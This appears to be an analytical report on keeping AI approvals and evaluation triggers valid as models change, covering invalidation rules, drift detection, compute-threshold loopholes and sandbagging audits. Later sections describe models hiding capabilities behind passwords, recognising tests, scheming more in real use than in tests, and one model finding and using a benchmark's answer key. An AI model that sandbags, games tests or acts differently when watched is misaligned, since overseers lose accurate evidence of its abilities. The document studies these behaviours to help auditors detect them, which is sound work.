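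A company that wants to keep using an approved tool has to argue that the earlier approval is still valid. *AC 20-115D*, a 2017 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), takes a similar approach to software processes that the FAA accepted on an earlier project. One condition for reusing them is that the company has not significantly changed the processes or the development environment, and it should support that claim with an analysis.

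The burden of proof matters most when nobody is paying attention, because it determines what happens by default. If a company moves a tool to a new environment and does nothing else, the tool's qualification does not carry over. Zietsman observes that AI practice has the opposite default, since people assume a deployed system is still valid until something goes wrong.

### Applying the standard to AI documents

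Zietsman proposes similar rules for the documents that govern AI systems, such as a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) or a company's policy on AI use. Each document would state which events make it invalid, when it expires if none of them occurs, and who must start the review.

The proposal covers documents, not the AI systems themselves, because aviation's methods depend on tracing each requirement to particular code. Engineers can often work out which parts of an ordinary program a change affects, but they can't do this reliably for a neural network, where extra training in one skill may alter behaviour that seems unrelated. An impact analysis for a new model must therefore consist largely of tests.

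Zietsman had five AI models score 34 governance documents, and every document scored zero for stating when it would stop being valid. Zietsman designed the scoring scheme and acknowledges a risk of circularity, but checking whether a document has an expiry condition takes little judgment. The more serious limit is that the sample is small and made up of prompts and similar instructions. Most of the developers' safety frameworks that METR compared do cover a related point, the timing of evaluations.

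Zietsman accepts that no document can control what an AI system does, and claims only that a stated expiry condition gives people an event to check for and a reason to review the system when it occurs. The condition is useful only if somebody is watching for the event.

Sometimes an approval stops being valid without any event to watch for. Engineers can verify that the neural network in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, matches a table of manoeuvres for every possible input. But the resulting safety guarantee depends on perfect sensors and cooperation from other aircraft. If the sensors prove unreliable, the guarantee fails even though nobody has changed the system. Zietsman therefore suggests that governance documents also list their assumptions, but concedes that methods for monitoring assumptions are less developed than dates and event triggers.

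### The Evidence Validity Register

*R-BED* gives a more detailed procedure for deciding how a change affects earlier evidence. Its Evidence Validity Register has a record for each test result that an approval relies on. Each record includes the claim the result supports, the test conditions, an owner, a review date and sometimes a fixed expiry date. It also includes "configuration pins", which identify the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and controls used in the test.

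The organisation then lists the components on which the result depends and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the organisation classifies the change as a patch, minor or major and looks up what to do:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
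| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

If the table calls for a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If it calls for a retest, the organisation cannot use the evidence for new decisions until it has repeated the test, but an existing approval can continue to rest on the evidence until a stated deadline. If the evidence is invalid, it no longer supports the claim, and the claim becomes unresolved. Whoever granted the approval has to reconsider it when evidence needs a retest or is invalid. The approval also cannot run beyond the expiry date of any evidence it depends on.

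*R-BED* applies the table to a hypothetical customer-service agent. Testers had tried 60 times to break the agent's refund limit, and a major change to the model invalidates those trials. The control that protects customers' data needs a retest, the evidence from a monitoring drill needs only a review, and the evidence from a drill that measured how quickly staff detect problems is unaffected. A patch to the prompt affects none of this evidence.

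The example also shows how much the outcome depends on the ratings. A separate server enforces the refund limit whatever the model produces, so an engineer applying DO-330's test could argue that the evidence is still valid with a new model. *R-BED* treats the dependency as critical, which is also reasonable because a new model might send requests in a form that nobody has tried. The first view requires no new trials and the second requires 60, so an auditor should ask for the reason behind each rating. The auditor should also ask how the size of a change was decided, because calling an update a patch instead of a major change can change the result from "invalid" to "review".

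The register is one author's proposal, and nobody has tested it on a real system. The author calls the table's entries illustrative defaults and reconstructed the dependency ratings to match earlier published results. The author also does not know how much work the records would take at scale.

### Live certification, invalidation lists and change control plans

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" for frontier AI companies. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the company deploys the model. A material change to these conditions would cause the certificate to be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, and would conduct a separate review for each release or serious incident. Software would monitor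 configuration and behaviour continuously.

The scheme depends on the meaning of "material", and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. Even aviation has trouble with this question. An advisory committee has recommended that the FAA develop a "multi-factor objective method" for deciding whether a change to a product is "substantial".

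Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, avoid part of this problem by listing kinds of change instead of setting a size. Their profile is a document in which a bank claims that an AI agent works reliably within stated limits. It has a validity period and an invalidation list that software can read. Changes that would ordinarily void the profile include:

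- using the agent in a new area of business
- allowing it to take more consequential actions
- removing a critical control
- letting agents delegate work to one another in new ways
- changing the model or its supporting software in a way that can alter tested behaviour.

Software can detect several of these by comparing the profile with the agent's current settings. For example, if an agent that could only draft emails can now send payments, the profile is void. The last item requires judgment. Read strictly, it covers almost every model update, but a developer that wants to avoid a retest could argue that it covers very few.

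An agent's use can also change while its settings stay the same, and a list of only technical changes would not cover this. Suppose a bank claims that a person approves every important action its agent takes, but after six months the reviewer approves each request within two seconds and never rejects one. Hsu and colleagues would reclassify this agent as more autonomous because the reviewer now approves by reflex. They suggest checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and occasionally inserting a wrong proposal to see whether the reviewer catches it.

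Shared platforms create the opposite problem, because one change can end many approvals at once. Under the same proposal, a material change to a bank's agent-building platform voids the profiles of the platform and of every agent that relies on it. The US bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on one platform. To limit this effect, the proposal requires platforms to track which agents depend on which component, so that an update to one tool voids only the profiles of agents that rely on it.

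Zietsman describes the predetermined change control plan, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) arrangement for medical devices. In the plan, the manufacturer defines in advance which kinds of change an algorithm may undergo and which performance specifications trigger a new submission to the FDA. For instance, a plan for software that detects skin cancer might allow retraining on images from new clinics, provided that the software still finds at least 90% of cancers in a fixed set of test images. If the retrained software found only 88%, the manufacturer would have to make a new submission.

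An invalidation list and a change control plan differ most in how they treat changes that nobody foresaw. Under an invalidation list, the approval stands, whereas under a change control plan the manufacturer has to make a new case, because the plan permits only the changes it lists. The plan is therefore closer to DO-330's burden of proof and safer where it is practical. It suits a product with one task and a clear measure of success. The permitted changes would be very hard to list for a general-purpose model, because its developer often cannot predict what an update will enable it to do.

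### Small changes that add up

*R-BED* acknowledges that its table does not handle a long series of patches and advises organisations to set a limit on cumulative change. The limit works only if they measure change from the right starting point.

Suppose a developer runs a quick hacking test on every version of a model and a full evaluation, which takes weeks, only when necessary. Its policy requires a full evaluation if a version scores at least 5 points more than the previous version. The last fully tested version scored 40, and each of the next five updates adds 4 points:

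| Version | Quick-test score | Rise over previous version | Rise over last fully tested version | Full evaluation if measured from last fully tested version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully tested) | 40 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 44 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 48 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | 52 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 56 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 5 | 60 | 4 | 4 | No |

The developer's policy never triggers a new evaluation, although the model has gained 20 points since its last full one. If the developer measures from the last fully tested version instead, the policy triggers two full evaluations, at the second and fourth updates. Version 5 is then only 4 points above a fully tested version.

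If *S<sub>k</sub>* is the score of version *k*, *r* is the last fully tested version and *d* is the permitted rise, the two rules are

$$S_k-S_{k-1}\ge d \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_k-S_r\ge d.$$

Under the first rule, *n* updates can add almost *nd* points without a full evaluation. Under the second, every version without a full evaluation is less than *d* points above one that had it. The first rule fails even if the developer is honest, because frequent small updates are a normal way to develop software.

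A company can also lose track of change when it replaces the version it compares against. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, studies this for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. Each update must pass a comparison with a fixed reference version. If the company wants a new reference, it first has to run a "bridge test" against the old one. Suppose an update may be at most *ε* points worse than the current reference, and each new reference may be at most *ρ* points worse than the one before. After *K* replacements, the largest permitted loss compared with the original is

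$$\varepsilon + K\rho.$$

Lonkar is concerned with the gradual loss of useful abilities, but the same sum applies to safeguards. If a model originally refuses 98% of harmful requests, *ε* is 2 points and *ρ* is 1 point, the refusal rate can fall by 6 points to 92% over four replacements. The latest model would then answer 8% of harmful requests, up from 2%, even though every step stayed within its limit. An auditor can add up the tolerances in advance and ask whether the total is acceptable. The sum holds only if the company uses the same test throughout and allows for sampling error at each step.

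### Undeclared dependencies

If a record in *R-BED*'s register lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest. But if the record lists some components and omits one, a change to the omitted component has no effect on the evidence.

Suppose testers approve an agent while its search tool covers only the company's documents. The approval record lists the model and the prompt but not the search tool. The supplier later extends the tool to the whole internet, where attackers can plant instructions for the agent to find. The old security test still appears valid because the recorded model and prompt haven't changed.

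The rule is also more lenient toward a misleading record than an empty one. If the owner lists only the format of the activity logs, as a peripheral dependency, the evidence remains valid after the model is completely replaced, whereas the same replacement would require a retest if nothing were listed. It would be better to treat every component in the configuration pins as critical by default, unless the owner has given a reason for a lower rating. This would add little paperwork because the pins are already in the record, and it would put the burden of proof where DO-330 puts it.

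An auditor can check a list of dependencies by experiment. In a copy of the system, the auditor changes a component that isn't on the list and repeats part of the original test. If the result changes by more than chance would explain, the list is incomplete. The auditor should also compare the pinned versions with the system now in use, because a supplier can update a model or tool without telling the companies that rely on it.

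### Drift detectors as triggers

A drift detector is software that compares current data with earlier data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set amount. It can catch changes that nobody announces, such as a shift in what users ask. It is also a trigger, so a badly chosen indicator or cut-off makes it miss real changes or raise false alarms.

A common mistake is to measure change against a moving baseline, such as the previous week, instead of the test period. Suppose 2% of an agent's questions were medical when testers approved it, and the share then rises by one percentage point a week. A detector that fires when the share differs by 5 points from the previous week's will never fire, even though 22% of the questions are medical after 20 weeks. A detector that compares each week with the test period would have fired in week 5.

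The detector may also measure the wrong kind of change. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* distinguishes a change in a system's inputs from a change in how those inputs relate to outcomes. A fraud model can receive transactions that look the same as last year's even though criminals have learned to imitate honest customers. Software that monitors only the inputs will not detect this. To detect it, the operator needs to know which transactions were fraudulent, and that information often arrives late or covers only some cases. An employer, for example, finds out how well the people it hired perform but not how those it rejected would have performed.

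Checking more often causes false alarms unless the cut-off allows for it. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 79\%$$

chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent. Lonkar warns against repeatedly checking a confidence interval designed for a single use, and divides a total error allowance among successive tests in proportion to 1/*j*<sup>2</sup>, where *j* is the number of the test. With a total allowance of 5%, the first test gets about 3% and the tenth only 0.03%. That keeps false conclusions rare over any number of tests, but the tenth needs about twice as much data as the first to reach the same precision.

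Detectors also need testing. *R-BED* includes drills in which staff simulate a problem and check that the monitoring leads to action in time. In its hypothetical example, an agent passes all 10 drills, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate still extends down to 69%.

### Constant retesting and stale approval

Auditors cannot repeat every test after every change to a frequently updated model. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single time horizon, and a company may release several updates in that time. Requiring full retesting could even reduce safety. If a one-line security fix voids an approval, the company has a reason to delay the fix. People who review dozens of trivial changes are also likely to stop reading them closely. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against over-reactivity.

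A proper retest also requires many test cases. An update can change the style of a model's answers so that an automatic scorer overrates them, so the scorer needs checking too. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, with a scorer that overrated every update enough to make harmful ones look beneficial. A method that relied on the scorer alone accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series. A method that checked the scorer against a trusted reference accepted no harmful updates. But with 5,000 test cases per measure and the same number of checks on the scorer, it also rejected about a third of the good updates. It accepted all the good updates only with 20,000 of each. The simulations used chosen error rates, so real systems may need more or fewer test cases and checks.

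A stale approval is easy to tolerate because it causes no trouble until it fails. The danger is greatest when the use has changed but the system has not. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* cites a study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Those using a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. If a hospital had offered the models to patients on the strength of those solo results, it would have had a recent test of an unchanged model but no valid evidence for that use.

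Calendar dates limit the damage from changes that every other trigger misses. A rough calculation can help in choosing the interval. Let *K* be the cost of a full retest, *λ* the number of important unnoticed changes per day, and *h* the expected harm for each day that an approval is stale. If the approval lasts *T* days, retesting costs *K*/*T* a day. An unnoticed change lasts *T*/2 days on average before the next test, which costs *λhT*/2 a day. The total is lowest when

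$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\lambda h}}.$$

If a retest costs $200,000, two changes a year go unnoticed, and each day under an outdated approval causes $10,000 of expected harm, the best interval between retests is about 85 days. If the harm is ten times greater, the interval falls to 27 days. The formula assumes that such changes are rare and that a retest will find them. Nobody knows the rate of unnoticed changes, *λ*, precisely, but the interval is inversely proportional to its square root, so an estimate four times too low only doubles the interval.

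*R-BED*'s illustrative limits are similar, ranging from 90 days for the most serious risks to a year for the mildest. Hsu and colleagues mention automatically revoking every profile after a set number of days unless the bank renews it using fresh information. The fresh information is essential because a manager who only signs the old profile again changes just its date.

The most workable policy combines these triggers. The developer runs quick tests on every version and a full evaluation when the cumulative change is large enough or a set date arrives. An urgent fix can go live immediately if the retest has a deadline, much as *R-BED* allows, but the company cannot use the old evidence to give the system more authority until the retest is complete.

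New evidence that contradicts the approval calls for a faster response. If researchers show that a hiring tool's test was flawed, an employer that waits for the next retest would reject more applicants on grounds it knows to be unsound. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends suspending the affected use, investigating how far the problem extends and reconsidering past decisions. It also recommends naming in advance the person who can suspend the system.

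## How developers and models can stay below a trigger

A developer that knows where a cut-off lies can plan its work to stay below it. This is manipulation only when it lowers the indicator without reducing the danger. A company that trains a smaller and weaker model to avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties has reduced the danger, which is roughly what lawmakers wanted. A model can also produce a misleadingly low reading without its developer's help, by underperforming on a test.

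### Gaps in compute thresholds

A developer could stay below a legal threshold by using techniques that save training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four of these techniques and proposes a remedy for each. Its US proposals concern Executive Order 14110, which required reports on models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and ended in January 2025, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The EU threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos discuss is still in force.

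| Technique | Saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model that is below the line | Not estimated | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Using an existing model to train a new one | Up to about tenfold | Cover the new model if the old one was above the line, or lower the line tenfold |
| Adding new parameters to a trained model and training further | 20% to 76% | Lower the line to allow for the saving |
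| Using more compute each time the model runs | About a hundredfold, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request | Add the equivalent amount of training compute |

The widest gap in the EU's rules concerns the second technique. A company can train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a smaller "student" that learned from it. The Act's preamble does not mention the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos note that this route's success depends on how thoroughly authorities verify compute reports and whether they look for unreleased models.

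Their two remedies for model reuse cover different cases. Under the first, a student falls within the rules whenever its teacher was above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Under the second, any model trained from another model faces a lower line of 10<sup>24</sup>. Three invented pairs show the difference:

| Teacher's training compute | Student's own compute | Covered under the teacher rule? | Covered under the tenfold rule? |
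|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes | Yes |
| 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | Yes |
| 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Yes | No |

The student in the last row may be too small to be dangerous, so the teacher rule can cover harmless models. The tenfold rule can do the same, because ten is close to the upper end of the savings. In one comparison plotted in the paper, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a saving of two and a half times. The teacher rule also depends on the teacher's compute, which the student's developer may not know. A team of six built Orca from the output of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not have to tell such a team how much compute it used. The rule therefore works best when one company owns both models, but in that case the company could hide the teacher.

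An auditor can look for a hidden teacher model by comparing the compute a company has bought with the compute used by its declared models. Suppose invoices show 400,000 chip-weeks on Nvidia A100s, and the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, for a total of about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the declared training runs add up to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the remaining 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> would be enough to train an undeclared model at twice the EU's threshold. That compute could also have gone to failed experiments or to serving customers, so the auditor would need the records of individual jobs. The auditor should also ask which model wrote any synthetic data in the student model's training set.

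A developer could also split a training run among several cloud providers so that no single workload attracts attention. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call this "compute structuring" in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and registration rules for hardware clusters as countermeasures.

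The proposed 15% allowance for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls with training compute *C* roughly as *C*<sup>−0.15</sup>. Pistillo and Villalobos take a 2% fall in error as the smallest improvement that is statistically detectable. This requires compute to rise by a factor of

$$0.98^{-1/0.15}\approx 1.144,$$

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. They want to spare the many people who adapt existing models cheaply. At the end of 2024 the Hugging Face model hub listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone.

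But an allowance also gives developers a second limit to stay below. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, add 14% in fine-tuning, just under the 15% allowance, and reach 1.03 × 10<sup>26</sup>, while the official total stayed at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The calculation also assumes that fine-tuning compute is worth about as much as any other training compute. Epoch AI's later work on reasoning models suggests that it can be worth far more, so 15% now looks much too high for a developer improving its own model. It would be better to count all of that developer's fine-tuning and keep the allowance for outsiders who adapt a finished model.

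When a developer enlarges a trained model, the EU's cumulative count probably includes the compute from both stages, but it isn't adjusted for the compute saved. Lowering the threshold to account for a saving of about half would put it at 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The more cautious version, based on the 76% saving, would put it at 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

Run-time compute is harder to fit into a threshold. Under the proposal, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations could count as a 10<sup>26</sup> model if it used 1,000 times the usual compute per request. But a developer or customer can change that amount after release, so a regulator would have to choose one figure, perhaps the largest amount the developer offers. Pistillo and Villalobos add that heavy use of run-time compute may be too expensive to be an attractive way to avoid the rules.

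They also acknowledge that their estimates of savings come from experiments not designed to measure savings. This is a weak basis for legal conversion factors. A regulator could more safely use the factors to decide which models below the threshold to test.

### Selective testing and reporting

A developer can also get below a cut-off by running several tests and reporting a favourable one. On a 20-task hacking test with a cut-off of 20%, a model whose true success rate is 25% has about a 23% chance of scoring too low to fire the trigger. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to

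$$1-(1-0.225)^5\approx 72\%.$$

A developer could stay below a trigger by leaving out some test results, even if every result it reported were genuine. An auditor can detect this if the developer enters each planned test and the model version in a register before running the test. The auditor can then ask for any missing result and check the computing logs for tests that the developer ran but never entered.

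The best-known proven case of evading a test is Volkswagen's. Software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled the pollution only then. Researchers measured the cars on the road and found higher emissions, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

In April 2025 Meta advertised a flattering leaderboard result for Llama 4 that came from an experimental chat version, not the version it released. Meta's announcement labelled the version as experimental, so the substitution is documented, but it doesn't show that Meta intended to deceive. A developer could make the same kind of substitution in a safety test, using a weaker version to stay below a trigger. An auditor can rule this out by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights.

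There is less evidence about safety triggers. Anthropic had the opportunity to edit METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5, but this does not show that it removed anything unfavourable. Two of Anthropic's biology trials ended below the preset threshold, but if each result were equally likely to fall on either side, both would fall below it one time in four. Near misses are a good reason to ask for the underlying data, but they are not evidence of manipulation.

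### Bunching tests

If many developers aim to stay just under a threshold, an unusually large number of models will end up there. Economists look for the same pattern in tax returns, where reported incomes can cluster just below the point at which a higher tax begins. In 2008, Justin McCrary published a formal test for this kind of manipulation, which compares the density of cases on either side of a cut-off.

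A simple version needs only a coin-flip calculation. Suppose 20 models used between half and twice the threshold amount of compute, and without avoidance each was equally likely to fall on either side. The chance of finding 16 or more below the line is

$$P(X\ge 16)=\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.5^{20}\approx 0.6\%.$$

This is strong evidence that something other than chance is at work. But it weakens quickly with fewer models or a less convenient assumption:

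| Models below the line | Chance that a single model falls below without avoidance | Chance of a result at least this lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 8 of 10 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 50% | 19% |
| 16 of 20 | 60% | 5.1% |

The last row matters because small models are more common than large ones, so an auditor should expect somewhat more than half of the models to be below the line even without avoidance. The first three matter because few models are near the line. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the end of 2024, including those far above it. With so few models, the test will also miss most moderate avoidance. If developers' efforts raised each model's chance of landing below the line from 50% to 70%, an auditor with 20 models would see 16 or more below it only 24% of the time.

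Undisclosed compute can mislead an auditor more than a small sample can, because it can create a pattern that isn't there. If 12 of the 20 models are below the line and 8 are above, the split is unremarkable. But if the developers of five models above the line keep their figures private, the auditor sees 12 below and 3 above. If models were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of seeing at least 12 of 15 below would be only 1.8%, so the auditor could wrongly suspect developers of deliberately staying under the line. Outside estimates only partly solve this, because an error of a factor of two could put many models between half and twice the threshold on the wrong side. The European Commission has better information, but providers must notify it only when a model is above the line, so it would have to request the figures for models below.

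An auditor can improve the test by checking whether models also bunch around a figure with no legal meaning, or bunched around the threshold before the law existed. If so, the cause is probably something else, such as the size of a standard computing cluster. Even a clear result shows only that developers responded to the threshold. To find out whether they reduced compute without reducing the danger, the auditor has to test the models just below the threshold.

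### The auditing game

Models can also stay below a trigger by sandbagging, which means concealing their true capability in an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether auditors could detect it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran the exercise with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic and published it in December 2025.

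A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them performed worse on certain tests unless their instructions contained a password. So that the organisers could verify that the ability was still there, each of these two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three did not hide any ability, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to confuse the auditors.

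The auditors were a "blue team" of similar size. They didn't know which models were sandbagging, how the red team had trained them or what the passwords were. They could compare each model with a small one known to be honest, but not with the other four. For each model they stated how likely it was to be sandbagging, first after 160 person-hours and then after another 80:

| Model | What it really was | Suspicion after first phase | Suspicion after second phase | Final answer |
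|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests, imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes changed language | 91% | 49% | Right |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, both worse than the average result of flipping a coin. Its members probably exaggerated their confidence, because to win they had to assign at least 90% suspicion to a sandbagger, but it was still clear which way they erred. In the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

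During that phase the team read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned to make the mistakes of a real, weaker model. The team mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for deceit because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Changing the prompts did not help much, since unrelated instructions sometimes raised the scores of honest models as much as those of sandbaggers.

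The best evidence in the first phase came from probes, simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. A probe for deception gave high readings on Cedar across many tests. But probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict on Cedar.

The blue team had done much better in an earlier practice game. In 40 person-hours, it identified one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three honest models. The models in that game were simpler, and the red team had made little effort to mislead the blue team. An auditor who validates a method only on easy cases will therefore overestimate how well it works against a determined developer.

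### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. For each task, it trained the suspect model on one correct answer from a stronger model and measured the change in its score. Cedar improved sharply on several tests, which revealed that it had been underperforming. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

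One demonstration always restored a model's full performance on tasks where it was sandbagging, but it also improved some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the honest reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. An auditor who accuses every model that gains at least 10 points would accuse Baobab. Requiring a 20-point gain would clear Baobab, but it would also clear a sandbagger hiding 15 points. The size of the gain isn't a reliable measure of concealment, since Oak's password improved its hacking score by only 13 points.

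For a capability trigger, an auditor only has to remove sandbagging, by making sure that no model is still underperforming, and doesn't have to detect it by working out why a score rose. Suppose the cut-off is a 20% success rate, and a model scores 12% at first and 31% after training on one demonstration. The trigger should fire on the 31%, whether the model was hiding its ability or the testers had failed to bring it out.

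The training must not teach the test. Most models in the game became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because their opponent always made the same moves, so they could copy the winning sequence. For a real trigger, testers should use fresh tasks that a model can't solve by copying the demonstration.

They also need a demonstration of the right kind of task. Training Cedar on one test improved its scores on most of the others, but training Oak on other tasks barely changed its hidden hacking ability. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore either one's performance. If a trigger concerns hacking, a demonstration from a chemistry test may therefore leave that ability hidden.

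Detecting deception still matters, because a model that deliberately deceives its testers is dangerous beyond the ability it hid. Developers who discover such deception might restrict the model's access to their own systems, which they would have no reason to do if they found only a poorly written prompt.

The study has important limits. Researchers trained the sandbagging directly into the models, as a malicious developer might. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning or resist the training that worked on Cedar and Oak. Both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, the tests had clear right answers, and there was only one blue team. The authors therefore give no detection rate. They recommend training on demonstrations for now, but demonstrations can be very hard to produce for open-ended work such as research. Rewarding good results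 instead can also fail, because a model that consistently underperforms may never produce one to reward.

### Later work on sandbagging

Asking models directly is not a good substitute. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models, including those from the auditing game. The ordinary Llama model that Cedar and Oak were built from falsely confessed on 3 of the 11 questions, and a smaller Llama model on 6. Three other ordinary models gave no false confessions. An auditor would have to know how often a particular model falsely confesses before treating its "yes" as evidence.

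*Propensities Please* (2026) tests whether a model is willing to sandbag. It gives the model harmless data-analysis questions but tells it that high scorers will lose some of their capabilities. If the model does worse when it believes this, it has shown a tendency to sandbag, but this doesn't show that it sandbagged in any earlier test. When a trigger depends on a test score, that tendency would be a good reason to distrust a low score and retest with training.

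*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) proposes an account of the internal mechanism behind sandbagging. Auditors could use it to bring out hidden abilities, but the paper warns that a bad actor could also use it to train sandbagging that resists auditors.

None of this shows that leading models are already sandbagging to stay below triggers. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model examine 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. The review found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected" by this method. That caveat is fair, given how easily Cedar's transcripts misled the blue team.

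### How well models recognise tests

To behave differently in a test, a model first has to recognise it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability, known as evaluation awareness, in 12 models. They asked each model to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

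These figures describe what models can do when asked. They don't show that models consider unprompted whether a conversation is a test, or that they change their behaviour as a result. A model could also lie about what it recognises, which the study does not test. A careless choice of transcripts can change the ranking, because about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations appeared came from which model had written the replies.

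There is also evidence that models recognize tests without being asked whether they are in one. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several findings from Anthropic. In about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said that it might be in a test. When researchers translated a model's internal activity into words, they found signs that it recognized a test in about 26% of problems from a software benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Searching a model's written reasoning for words such as "test" will therefore miss many cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports extremely few such written statements in its own tests and treats the figure as a lower bound for the same reason.

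In one incident, a model clearly scored higher because it recognized a test. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it noticed their unusual form, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. An inflated score like this could make a capability trigger fire when it shouldn't.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Experiments differ on whether a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, a model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed such reasoning and fewer when they inserted it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models when they added or removed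 such reasoning. The results may be compatible because they concern different models and behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high score on EvalDetectBench is therefore a reason to treat a model's test results with caution, but it doesn't justify rejecting them.

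Most of these experiments test whether models behave well, not how capable they are. A model that behaves better when watched can avoid setting off a trigger based on misconduct, but to avoid setting off a capability trigger, it must also deliberately underperform on the tests. The evidence that models deliberately underperform without being prompted to is much weaker.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the difference directly. If *P<sub>T</sub>* is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and *P<sub>D</sub>* the rate in conditions that resemble real use, the evaluation differential is

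$$ED=P_T-P_D.$$

In one hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If other evidence indicates that it schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, the rate in real use is 25% and the trigger should have fired. More ordinary test runs wouldn't reveal this, because they would only make the 5% estimate more precise. Averaging the results from the two conditions wouldn't reveal it either, because a model that misbehaves half the time everywhere has the same average as one that always misbehaves in real use and never in tests.

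The auditor therefore has to give the model the same tasks in both settings and score them in the same way. Real users' requests are a good source of tasks where privacy rules allow their use. Some dangerous tasks have no realistic equivalent, so the difference between the two settings stays unknown for them. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also alter the activity associated with recognising a test. When Hua and colleagues did this to a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, it acted as it did with real users.

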